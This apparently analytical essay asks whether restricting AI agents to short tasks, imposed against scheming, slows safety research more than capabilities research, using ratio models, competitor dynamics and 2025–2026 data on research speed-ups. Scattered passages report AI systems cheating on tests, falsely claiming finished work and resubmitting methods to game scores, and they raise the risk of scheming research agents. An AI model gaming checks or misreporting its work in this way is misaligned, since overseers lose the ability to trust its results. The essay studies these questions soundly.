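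Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, every study misses the system. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 10%, a hundred times as high.

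This is a particular problem under a rule that allows only short tasks, because the laboratory must divide the assessment into pieces. Bowkis and colleagues discuss dividing hard judgements as a way for people to supervise AI systems, but they say that some pieces will still require difficult judgement and that existing methods do not recombine the pieces properly when their uncertainties are related. An agent that spends two hours on one study may be unable to detect that nine other studies share the same assumption, so someone still has to consider all the evidence together.

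But an agent without a time limit could make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' research errors to be harder to find than human errors, partly because training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors are ones people tend to miss. Agents can also make strange mistakes, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Neither problem depends on a short limit. If fuzzy research goes badly with or without a limit, removing it wouldn't help much, and s could be close to 1 because the agents' work has little value either way.

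Even crisp tasks need more than an automatic score. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such cheating would make automatic checks less reliable in capabilities research too, so c may be lower than the supply of scores suggests.

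Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep most of the important fuzzy work in the early stages of automation, choosing the direction and assembling the safety assessment while agents run the experiments. Later, they expect agents to propose new research programmes and write more of the assessments. A short limit would therefore slow conceptual safety work very little at first and possibly a great deal later.

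### Agents that mitigated ten known failures

The most direct evidence on what safety research agents can do comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers asked agents to retrain small AI models to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

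For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel, each repeating the same cycle. The agent read the survey and the earlier results, searched the web, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper. A monitoring program inspected the code, and the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the outcome and posted the result for all five agents to read. The cycle continued for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving.

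The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For one test, this was

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

so a model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to a perfect 1. Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them. A method that failed to improve any one of the tests scored zero overall, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

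For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on a test that the agents never saw. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

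The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But a developer may care more about what a good method costs than about whether the comparison was fair, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Whether a short cap would have stopped this work depends on what the developer limits. Each cycle began with a fresh session, and the agent kept track of its attempts in a memory file. If five agents produced 150 scored methods in 48 hours, each method took an average of 1.6 agent-hours, so a two-hour cap on each session would probably have changed little. A two-hour cap on the whole search would have mattered much more, because the agents would usually not yet have beaten the best human idea by then.

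A limit measured in hours of human work could have ruled out even one cycle. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, without coding or testing it. An agent that surveys methods, writes the code, trains a model and documents the result might do several days of human work in under two hours.

A strict ban on memory would have removed both the memory file and the shared results. When Chen and colleagues removed only the shared results in a search on flattery, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible gain. They ran each version once, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A human reviewer spending 15 minutes per method would also have needed 37.5 hours to check 150 methods. The experiment used a monitoring program instead, and a later review of 1,601 methods found cheating in 39 (2.4%). Most of those cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the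 hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Some of the follow-up work ran longer. Twelve agents spent a week reducing all ten faults together in a larger model, and another twelve did the same with a second model. Separately, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a broad behavioural test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A long search can thus consist of many short attempts, at least when a program scores each one and the agents can keep notes.

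The experiment leaves much of the case for a high s untested. Chen and colleagues did not retrain Claude Opus 4.8 on short episodes, so we don't know whether an agent trained that way would be as good at finding methods. They also chose faults that already had tests. A laboratory could use much the same procedure to raise a coding score, so the result doesn't suggest that a short limit would hurt safety research less than capabilities research.

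Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. Some of the harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. A developer that bans long runs would struggle to study these faults. It would have less need to study them if it never deployed long-running agents, but its research would help anyone who did deploy them less.

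### The sign depends on the work and on the rule

For work with a quick, reliable score, s and c are probably about equal. Reducing a known fault and raising a coding score involve similar cycles of training and testing, and the same programs can check both. This comparison is the best supported, but it is based on the similarity of the work rather than measurements of either fraction.

For experiments that need interpretation, the comparison could favour either s or c. Safety researchers may be able to learn more from short experiments, which would favour s. Capabilities researchers may spend more of their time waiting for large training runs, which would favour c because a limit on agents doesn't slow those runs.

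For conceptual work, the answer depends on how much of the work agents do. In an invented 100-hour project, people think for 90 hours and agents work for ten. If hourly human checks cut the agents' speed to 0.30 of its former level, their part takes 33 hours, and the project retains 0.81 of its speed. If agents later do 80 of the 100 hours under the same checks, the project retains only 0.35. A capabilities project with the same 80 hours of agent work, but with automatic checks that preserve 0.86 of the agents' speed, would retain 0.88. So s could fall well below c as agents take over conceptual safety work, unless they are so bad at it that limiting them loses nothing.

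Research on long-running agents loses heavily in both safety and capabilities. This probably sets capabilities research back more, since developers have strong commercial reasons to invest in such agents.

The type of restriction also matters. A limit on training episodes directly hinders the part of capabilities research that develops long-horizon agents, so it is more likely to leave s above c. A cap on running time with human checks slows work that lacks automatic scores, so it is more likely to leave s below c. A ban on memory would hinder any long search and make it especially hard to assemble a safety assessment from many studies.

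For a developer that limits training and leaves conceptual questions mostly to people, s is probably somewhat higher than c. This judgement is weak, and the order could reverse as automation advances. Neither the arguments nor the experiment supports a numerical estimate of the difference.

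## What changes when the comparison is with an unrestricted competitor?

Carlsmith describes AI safety in terms of two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which speed up the work further. In the safety loop, AI systems help with work that keeps people safe, such as alignment research, risk estimation and coordination between institutions. Better systems can help more with this work.

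Carlsmith gave a simple model of how the loops interact in an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. The capability frontier is the most powerful system a developer has built, and the safety range is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The frontier has to stay below the range all the way up to superintelligence, so the safety loop must either raise the range fast enough or help people hold the frontier back. Carlsmith worries most about the case where AI systems do most of the capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. A developer that puts tight limits on its safety research agents moves some way towards that case.

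The capability loop is also more direct than the safety loop, because better capabilities research produces better research agents. Better safety research mainly produces agents that people can trust, which speeds up later work only if a lack of trust was slowing it down.

Carlsmith's model has a single developer that controls both the capability frontier and the safety range. With two developers, one can advance the frontier while the other does much of the work on the range. This makes Carlsmith's worry about short-horizon methods more serious, because a competitor may be using the long-horizon methods that outperform them.

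### Two ratios

Suppose that a developer normally completes S units of safety research and C units of capabilities research a month. Its ratio of safety to capabilities progress is S/C. Under the restriction it completes sS and cC, so the ratio becomes

(s/c) × (S/C)

This is the within-laboratory comparison. If an unrestricted competitor sets the pace of capabilities, C stays as it was and only the safety research slows. The ratio becomes

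s × (S/C)

This cross-developer comparison no longer includes c. The values of s and c below are illustrative, as are all other numbers in this section without a named source.

| Retained fractions | Within one laboratory (s/c) | Against an unrestricted competitor (s) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.4, c = 0.5 | 0.8, a 20% loss | 0.4, a 60% loss |
| s = 0.6, c = 0.4 | 1.5, a 50% gain | 0.6, a 40% loss |

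With the first pair of values, the competitor triples the loss. With the second pair, a restriction that seemed to favour safety sets it back. A developer could correctly work out that the restriction hurts its capabilities research more than its safety research and still wrongly conclude that the restriction favours safety, because the capabilities research it gave up did not determine the pace.

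The second ratio can show a gain only if s is above 1, meaning the restriction speeds up safety research. This is possible where ordinary training would teach agents to cheat, as in the MONA coding experiment, but a developer can't count on it across a whole research programme.

### Safety work done before a dangerous capability arrives

The ratios are easier to interpret as amounts of work. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at normal speed and the developer completes one unit of safety research a month. The developer will have completed 24 units when the capability arrives.

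The restriction gives the developer more time only if it delays the frontier. When the developer adopts it, s is 0.6 and c is 0.4. If nobody else is working on the capability, it arrives after 60 months, and the developer has completed 36 units by then. If an unrestricted competitor is level with the developer, the capability still arrives after 24 months, and the developer has completed only 14.4 units.

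*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies Carlsmith's model to the effects of racing. Faster development gives AI systems at each capability level less time to contribute to safety research before the next level arrives, so less safety work is complete at every level. The same reasoning supports slowing down, but only when the frontier itself slows.

Delay is not enough either, because extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, as Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). With s at 0.4 and c at 0.5, a developer with no competitors would delay the capability to 48 months but complete only 19.2 units of safety research, fewer than the original 24.

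A shortfall matters more the closer the frontier is to the safety range. If the range is far above the frontier, the developer can lose 40% of its safety research without much harm, but if the two are close, the loss could be decisive.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the link between research and risk more smoothly. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, and a year of safety research at the normal pace multiplies the hazard of every later system by about 0.36. If a developer did 60% of the normal amount of safety research over 18 months, the hazard at the end would be about 1.9 times what it would have been with the full amount. Gan chose the model's numbers to match a scenario, so this only illustrates how a moderate loss of research could greatly increase risk.

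### When several developers share the work

The cross-developer comparison is an extreme case because it assumes that the cautious developer does all the safety research and contributes nothing to the capability frontier. Usually, safety and capability progress each come from several places.

Let σ be the share of all safety research that the restricted developers do, and w their share of progress at the capability frontier, both measured before the restriction. The restricted developers' safety contribution falls from σ to σs, while everyone else still contributes 1 − σ. Their contribution to the frontier falls from w to wc, while everyone else still contributes 1 − w. The restriction therefore multiplies the overall ratio of safety to capabilities progress by

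(σs + 1 − σ) / (wc + 1 − w)

Suppose that σ is 0.8, s is 0.6 and c is 0.4. Safety research falls to 0.68 of its former speed. If w is 0.3, the frontier slows to 0.82 of its former speed, and the factor is 0.83, a loss. If w is 0.6, the frontier slows to 0.64, and the factor is 1.06, a small gain.

The factor is above 1 only if

σ(1 − s) < w(1 − c)

The left side is the fraction of the world's safety research that the restriction removes, and the right side is the fraction of frontier progress it removes. In this example the two are equal when w is about 0.53.

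| Share of safety research (σ) | Share of frontier progress (w) | Factor with s = 0.6, c = 0.4 | Factor with s = 0.4, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When σ and w are both 1, every developer has adopted the restriction, and the factor is s/c. The within-laboratory comparison is therefore correct for a rule that applies to the whole industry.

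It also gives the right direction whenever σ and w are equal, because the condition reduces to s being larger than c. For example, a developer with 30% of both kinds of work gains if the limits hurt its capabilities research more than its safety research, although the gain shrinks from 50% to 7%. Competition therefore doesn't reverse the answer unless the cautious developers do a much larger share of the safety research than of the frontier capabilities research, which is plausible if developers who are cautious about scheming also tend to be interested in safety research.

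Safety research outside the restricted developers also limits the damage. If a developer with no influence on the frontier does 30% of the world's safety research and s is 0.6, the restriction reduces the world's safety research by 12%. Universities and government institutes count towards the other 70% if their work is useful for the most capable systems.

The formula adds the developers' contributions, so it best fits a field in which they build on each other's results. Gan analyses an idealised case in which every laboratory publishes its capabilities findings immediately and all work from one shared frontier that depends on their average research effort. One developer's restriction would then slow everybody in proportion to its share. But real developers keep some findings private and publish others late.

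### How long does a lead last?

Adding up developers' contributions makes less sense when they keep their findings to themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines the frontier as the higher of two firms' capabilities. Under that definition, a cautious developer controls the frontier completely while it is ahead, so w is 1, and w drops to 0 once a competitor overtakes it.

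Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the restricted pace, and suppose that the competitor moves p times as fast. Each month the leader makes one month of progress and the competitor makes p, so the gap shrinks by p − 1. The lead lasts

L / (p − 1) months

A cautious developer with a three-month lead stays ahead for 12 months if its competitor is 1.25 times as fast, but for only three months if the competitor is twice as fast.

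The units of the lead matter, because three months of work at full speed takes more than three months at the restricted pace. If the two developers were equally fast before the restriction, then p is 1/c, and a lead of M months at full speed lasts M/(1 − c) months. For example, a three-month lead lasts five months when c is 0.4.

In the earlier example, the leader is 24 months from a dangerous capability without the restriction and 60 months from it with the restriction. A competitor three months behind the unrestricted leader would reach it in 27 months, so the competitor gets there first. The restriction therefore delays the capability by three months, and a stricter limit could not delay it further. If the cautious developer does all the safety research, at 0.6 of its normal speed, it completes 16.2 units in those 27 months, compared with 24 units in 24 months without the restriction.

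The result is different if the dangerous capability is only two months away at full speed. The restricted leader then reaches it in five months, at the same time as the competitor, and completes three units of safety research instead of two. A lead therefore makes the restriction more useful against the next dangerous capability than against one that is years away.

The developer could also lift the restriction when the competitor catches up. In the 24-month example, it would complete three units during the first five months. Both developers would then be 22 months from the capability, and it would complete another 22 units at full speed, for a total of 25. This is slightly more than the 24 units it would have completed with no restriction and far more than the 16.2 it would complete by keeping the restriction. But this requires the developer to start using long-horizon agents after five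 months, when the systems are more capable and its original reason for avoiding such agents may be stronger.

Fudenberg and Koh also study a leader that uses up its lead. In one of their equilibria, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. But they assume that safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so a pause doesn't slow safety research. The case for pausing in their model is therefore stronger than the case for a restriction that also slows safety research.

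### Competitors that react

The calculations so far assume that the competitor keeps the same speed whatever the cautious developer does. But the competitor might slow down because it feels less pressure to hurry, or speed up because it could now take the commercial lead.

Gan estimates how competitors would react in a model of three equal laboratories. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. At first, each puts 50% of its computing power into capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one laboratory cuts its capabilities research to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three made the same deep cut, it would fall to 6%. One laboratory's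 restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. For milder cuts, to 5% or 10% of computing power, the shares are 28% and 30%.

Gan's rivals slow down, but this delays their arrival only slightly. In the model, halving the share of computing power that goes to research delays arrival from 18 months to 22.1, because extra computing power has diminishing returns and the total supply keeps growing. By the same formula, rivals that cut their share from 50% to 35% arrive after about 20 months. If the restriction slowed the cautious developer's safety research to 0.6 of its normal speed, the rivals would have to take 30 months to arrive for that developer to complete as much safety research as it would otherwise have done in 18.

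Even the direction of rivals' reaction is uncertain. Gan finds that when one of several equal laboratories makes a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a laboratory earns without winning it, and speed up if the prize is small. The model's main example lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about mutual restraint. In their model, firms can see each other's progress and respond to it. Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and at high risk only restraint is stable. However, a firm that is behind in the restrained equilibrium still races until it catches up. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds. Assuming a fixed competitor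 may therefore be reasonable while the cautious developer is ahead, but too pessimistic once the competitor has caught up.

Falling behind may also affect the cautious developer's own behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices, so a safe choice by one player might encourage a safe choice by the other. A simplified game is weak evidence about companies, but this one suggests that a developer would find its restriction hardest to keep after a competitor passed it.

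Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 makes a related argument about pausing development. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. The policy says this situation has not yet arisen. It also lists measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

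The argument comes from a company that would lose revenue by pausing, but it accounts for an effect on safety research that the formulas omit by treating s as constant. A restricted developer that falls behind may lose customers, staff, money for computing power and the chance to study the most capable systems. Its safety research could then keep slowing long after the initial effect of the restriction.

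### Safety research that the competitor never uses

The cross-developer comparison also assumes that the competitor would have used the cautious developer's safety research. If it would not have, slowing that research does not affect the safety of the competitor's systems.

Suppose the cautious developer does 80% of the world's safety research and the competitor does the other 20%, with s at 0.6. If the competitor can use all of the cautious developer's work, the restriction lowers the total safety research available to the competitor by 32%. If only a quarter of that work reaches the competitor in a usable form, the loss is 20%, and if none does, the loss is zero.

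The unrestricted competitor's systems were less safe from the start. A developer arguing against a restriction can't claim that its safety research protects the whole industry unless other developers adopt the results. Publishing them may not be enough, because a method for monitoring two-hour tasks, for example, may work poorly on a competitor's agents that run for weeks.

A restricted developer can also learn from its competitor's capabilities publications, and so may keep up better than its own research would allow. This raises c and gives the developer's safety researchers better agents, but it doesn't slow the competitor.

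### Progress that builds on itself

The formulas so far assume constant speeds. The feedback loops make that doubtful, because agents that speed up capabilities research can produce better agents.

Suppose that an unrestricted developer's research speed doubles every six months, and that a restriction with c at 0.5 stretches this to 12 months and immediately cuts safety research to 0.6 of its normal speed. After a year, safety research would run at four times its original speed without the restriction, but at only 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times, with it. The retained fraction, s, has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 because the safety researchers are working with weaker agents than they would otherwise have had. In this case s depends on c, and slowing capabilities research inside the cautious laboratory eventually slows its safety research too. The lead also disappears sooner than L/(p − 1), because p grows.

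It is uncertain whether progress compounds in this way. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than enough improvement to produce the next doubling. If it yields too little, growth slows, and the gap between the two developers need not widen as it does in the example.

The paper also distinguishes research that makes AI systems more capable from research that makes them cheaper to run. More capable models increase what automated researchers can achieve, while cheaper models allow a developer to run more of them. Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and the acceleration can't continue. Efficiency research can be scored quickly and reliably, so it may continue almost unaffected under a short-horizon limit. A restriction that mainly slows the development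 of long-horizon agents might therefore do little to stop the acceleration from compounding.

The essential tasks that improve least take up a growing share of the resources research needs and eventually determine its overall speed. If assembling a safety assessment is one of those tasks and the restriction slows it, speeding up everything else will help less and less. The same applies to capabilities research that depends on a task the restriction slows.

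The ratio may get worse even without a restriction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. In the research talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues more firmly that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment. If so, a factor of 0.6 applies to a ratio that is already falling, and the cautious developer has less room to absorb the loss.

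### The quality of the safety research

Counting units of safety research also assumes that a unit is worth the same with or without the restriction. If the restriction makes each unit q times as valuable, the cross-developer factor becomes qs. If s is 0.6, the restriction breaks even when q is about 1.67.

The value could rise because restricted agents may be less likely to sabotage the research, or because frequent checks catch mistakes early. It could fall because researchers can't study faults that appear only in long-running agents. The developer would find it hard to measure q, for the same reason Chan and colleagues think safety progress is hard to measure.

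Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how much automation speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research, using tests of AI systems and surveys of staff. These figures could help a developer estimate s and c. To estimate w, it would also need to know how much its competitors contribute to the frontier, which it can't learn from its own records.

### Limiting capabilities work only

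A developer could apply the limit to capabilities research and exempt safety research. Then s is 1, and the general factor becomes

1 / (wc + 1 − w)

This ratio can't fall below 1. With c at 0.4, it is 1.22 if the restricted developers account for 30% of frontier progress and 1.56 if they account for 60%. If they have no influence on the frontier, it stays at 1. The cross-developer loss disappears, at least initially, but if progress compounds, slower capabilities research still gives the safety researchers weaker agents later.

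A serious drawback of the exemption is that the safety research agents may still be schemers. If so, agents with long-term goals would be working on the methods people hope will detect such goals. The developer would have to control that danger by other means.

How easily a developer can exempt safety research depends on the rule. The developer can cap running time on capabilities projects and lift the cap for safety projects. Limiting the length of training episodes for only one kind of research is harder, because an agent trained on month-long safety projects can probably also do month-long capabilities projects. The developer would have to train separate agents or prevent its capabilities researchers from using the long-horizon ones.

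Safety and capabilities research also overlap. Carlsmith points out that scalable oversight is central to capabilities research as well, so exempting it as safety research could produce better training signals for capable agents. If the exemption is defined broadly, much of the restricted research may continue as safety research, and c will be closer to 1 than the developer intended.

Gan's calculation of unilateral restraint fits a capabilities-only limit better than a limit on all research, because the laboratory that slows down in the model continues its safety research. Most of the benefit comes from that laboratory's own systems. Even if its two rivals had not reacted, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each of the three laboratories contributes separately to the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the hazard depends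 only on the most capable system, so a developer level with its rivals would achieve nothing by slowing down unless they did too. The value of a capabilities-only limit to a developer without a lead therefore depends largely on whether any advanced system could start a catastrophe or only the most advanced one.

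## How large is the gap likely to be on the evidence of 2025 and 2026?

The more AI agents speed up research, the more speed a developer can lose by restricting them. If agents have doubled its research speed and it stops using them, it keeps half of that speed, a retained fraction of 0.5. A limit on task length should slow it less, because agents can still do short tasks.

Let u be research speed with unrestricted agents divided by speed with no AI help, and let k be the share of the extra speed that survives the restriction. The retained fraction is then

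(1 + k(u − 1)) / u

The worst case is 1/u, when the limits remove all of the extra speed. This assumes that staff can still work as well without agents as they used to.

### How much agents speed up research

The newest evidence is a METR report from autumn 2026 on Anthropic's internal progress, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The report found that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The report measures progress on Anthropic's own capability index and uses unpublished data, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

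Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that by early November Anthropic had acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. This is a second-hand account from someone who made a video on the subject for a campaign group, the Midas Project, and "could be" is a weak claim. If it is right, and METR's 80% applies to the same acceleration, then AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase from an old pace of 1 to a new pace of 2, and Anthropic would advance at 1.2 without it. That makes u about 1.67 (2/1.2), and a total ban on agents would leave Anthropic with 0.6 of its present pace.

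This estimate fits an earlier statement from Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Larger figures come from surveys of staff and counts of output. Anthropic's researchers put their own speed-up at roughly fourfold in the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think this is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites its previous research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such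 surveys.

Output counts are even harder to convert into research speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company admits that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, according to Tom's Hardware. On an internal test of making training code run faster, Anthropic's models improved from roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. However, the test provides an immediate score, which is not available in much of research.

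### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic also measures automation by rating its research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

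According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The 26% is therefore Anthropic's own rating of how its staff and agents divide the work, and does not measure how much sooner they finish it.

The index can be consistent with a speed-up of less than two, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI. Suppose also that led work takes no human time, the 64% at level 3 goes 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% goes no faster. The work then takes 53% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.9. The remaining tasks limit the speed-up even though about a quarter of the work takes no human time.

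OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports different measurements. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than its people's total working time.

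If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, this would mean a speed-up of about fourfold. OpenAI does not claim this, and it expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its usage figures. Experiments per researcher were higher in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power. The median researcher spends over $600 a day on agents at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users spend over $7,000, so a restriction would affect some projects far more than others.

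### How much of the speed would survive

OpenAI has also published the closest available evidence of what a limit on task length would interrupt. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and estimate task length, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

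On tasks of this length, a limit of four hours of human work would often stop an agent that would have needed help anyway, which suggests that k is fairly high today. But an intervention might be a one-line correction, while a restricted developer would have to review the work properly each time the agent reached its limit. Nearly half of the successful tasks needed no intervention, and that share may grow. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July and that researchers increasingly delegate longer tasks.

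According to Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process. If he is right, a short-horizon restriction currently puts a developer at little disadvantage, because it permits most of what agents do well. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This fits Naam's reading, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision that sets the direction of a month's work may take only a paragraph to write.

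A restricted developer could try to replace one long run with many short ones. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* suggests that this would work only for some research. Naam finds that adding parallel agents helps solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. He notes that there is little experimental data so far. If the pattern holds, k would be high for large numbers of separate experiments and low for a single difficult problem that needs sustained work.

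Reviewing could be the tightest constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. If a limit required more human checks, the developer would therefore quickly run short of reviewers, unless a program did the extra checks.

None of these sources measures k, so the table shows the retained fraction for a range of values.

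| Speed-up from unrestricted agents (u) | A quarter of the gain survives | Half survives | Three quarters survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 1.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The values of 0.4 and 0.6 in the earlier illustrations are pessimistic for 2026. With a speed-up of 1.67, safety research would fall to 0.6 only if it lost all help from agents, and it could not fall to 0.4. As the speed-up grows, the retained fraction approaches k, so how much agents can achieve in short tasks eventually matters more than the exact speed-up.

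The published figures cover AI research as a whole, and Chan and colleagues warn that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. If agents have helped safety research less, the restriction would slow it less now, but it is also already falling behind capabilities research.

### Computing power protects capabilities progress

A restriction on agents slows research but not the purchase of chips, and a large part of capabilities progress comes from using more chips. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about three to ten a year, depending on the estimate.

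The two multiply, so by these figures algorithms account for roughly 40% to 60% of the combined growth. If a restriction slowed a developer's algorithmic research to 80% of its former speed, its overall capabilities progress would slow only to about 90%.

Safety research has no equivalent protection, except insofar as more computing power allows more safety experiments. So even if agents contribute equally to both kinds of research, restricting them could slow progress on safety more than progress on frontier capabilities. This advantage for capabilities would shrink if the restricted developer lost revenue and could afford fewer chips. It would also shrink as automation advanced, because algorithms would then account for more of the progress.

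### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

A gap that is small today could grow quickly if better agents produce better agents fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, work out how strong this feedback would have to be. Progress in AI capabilities accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort
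- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- the points of capability gained from a given proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last quantity at 6.5, because multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

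One estimate of the actual rise comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave no clear speed-up with the earlier model and that the staff's estimate of a fourfold speed-up with the later one is right. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a gain of 9% per point is within a factor of two of the threshold. Much of this difference could come from how much one trusts the staff's estimate. If the true gain over the 16 points was between 1.4 and 2 times, the gain per point was about 2% to 4%, and the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times stronger.

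An average can also hide a recent change. If the speed-up really was fourfold, and it rose from two to four over the last four of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has probably been increasing, citing OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

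Even a loop below the threshold amplifies losses. In the same model, a direct setback to algorithmic progress eventually grows to a little over twice its original size when the rate is 9%, because weaker systems contribute less to the next ones. When the rate is 2%, the setback grows by about a sixth. A developer that restricts its capabilities research therefore falls further behind than the first year's figures suggest.

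The lack of visibly explosive progress is only limited reassurance. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, and this can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, so speed alone is not enough to tell whether improvements are compounding.

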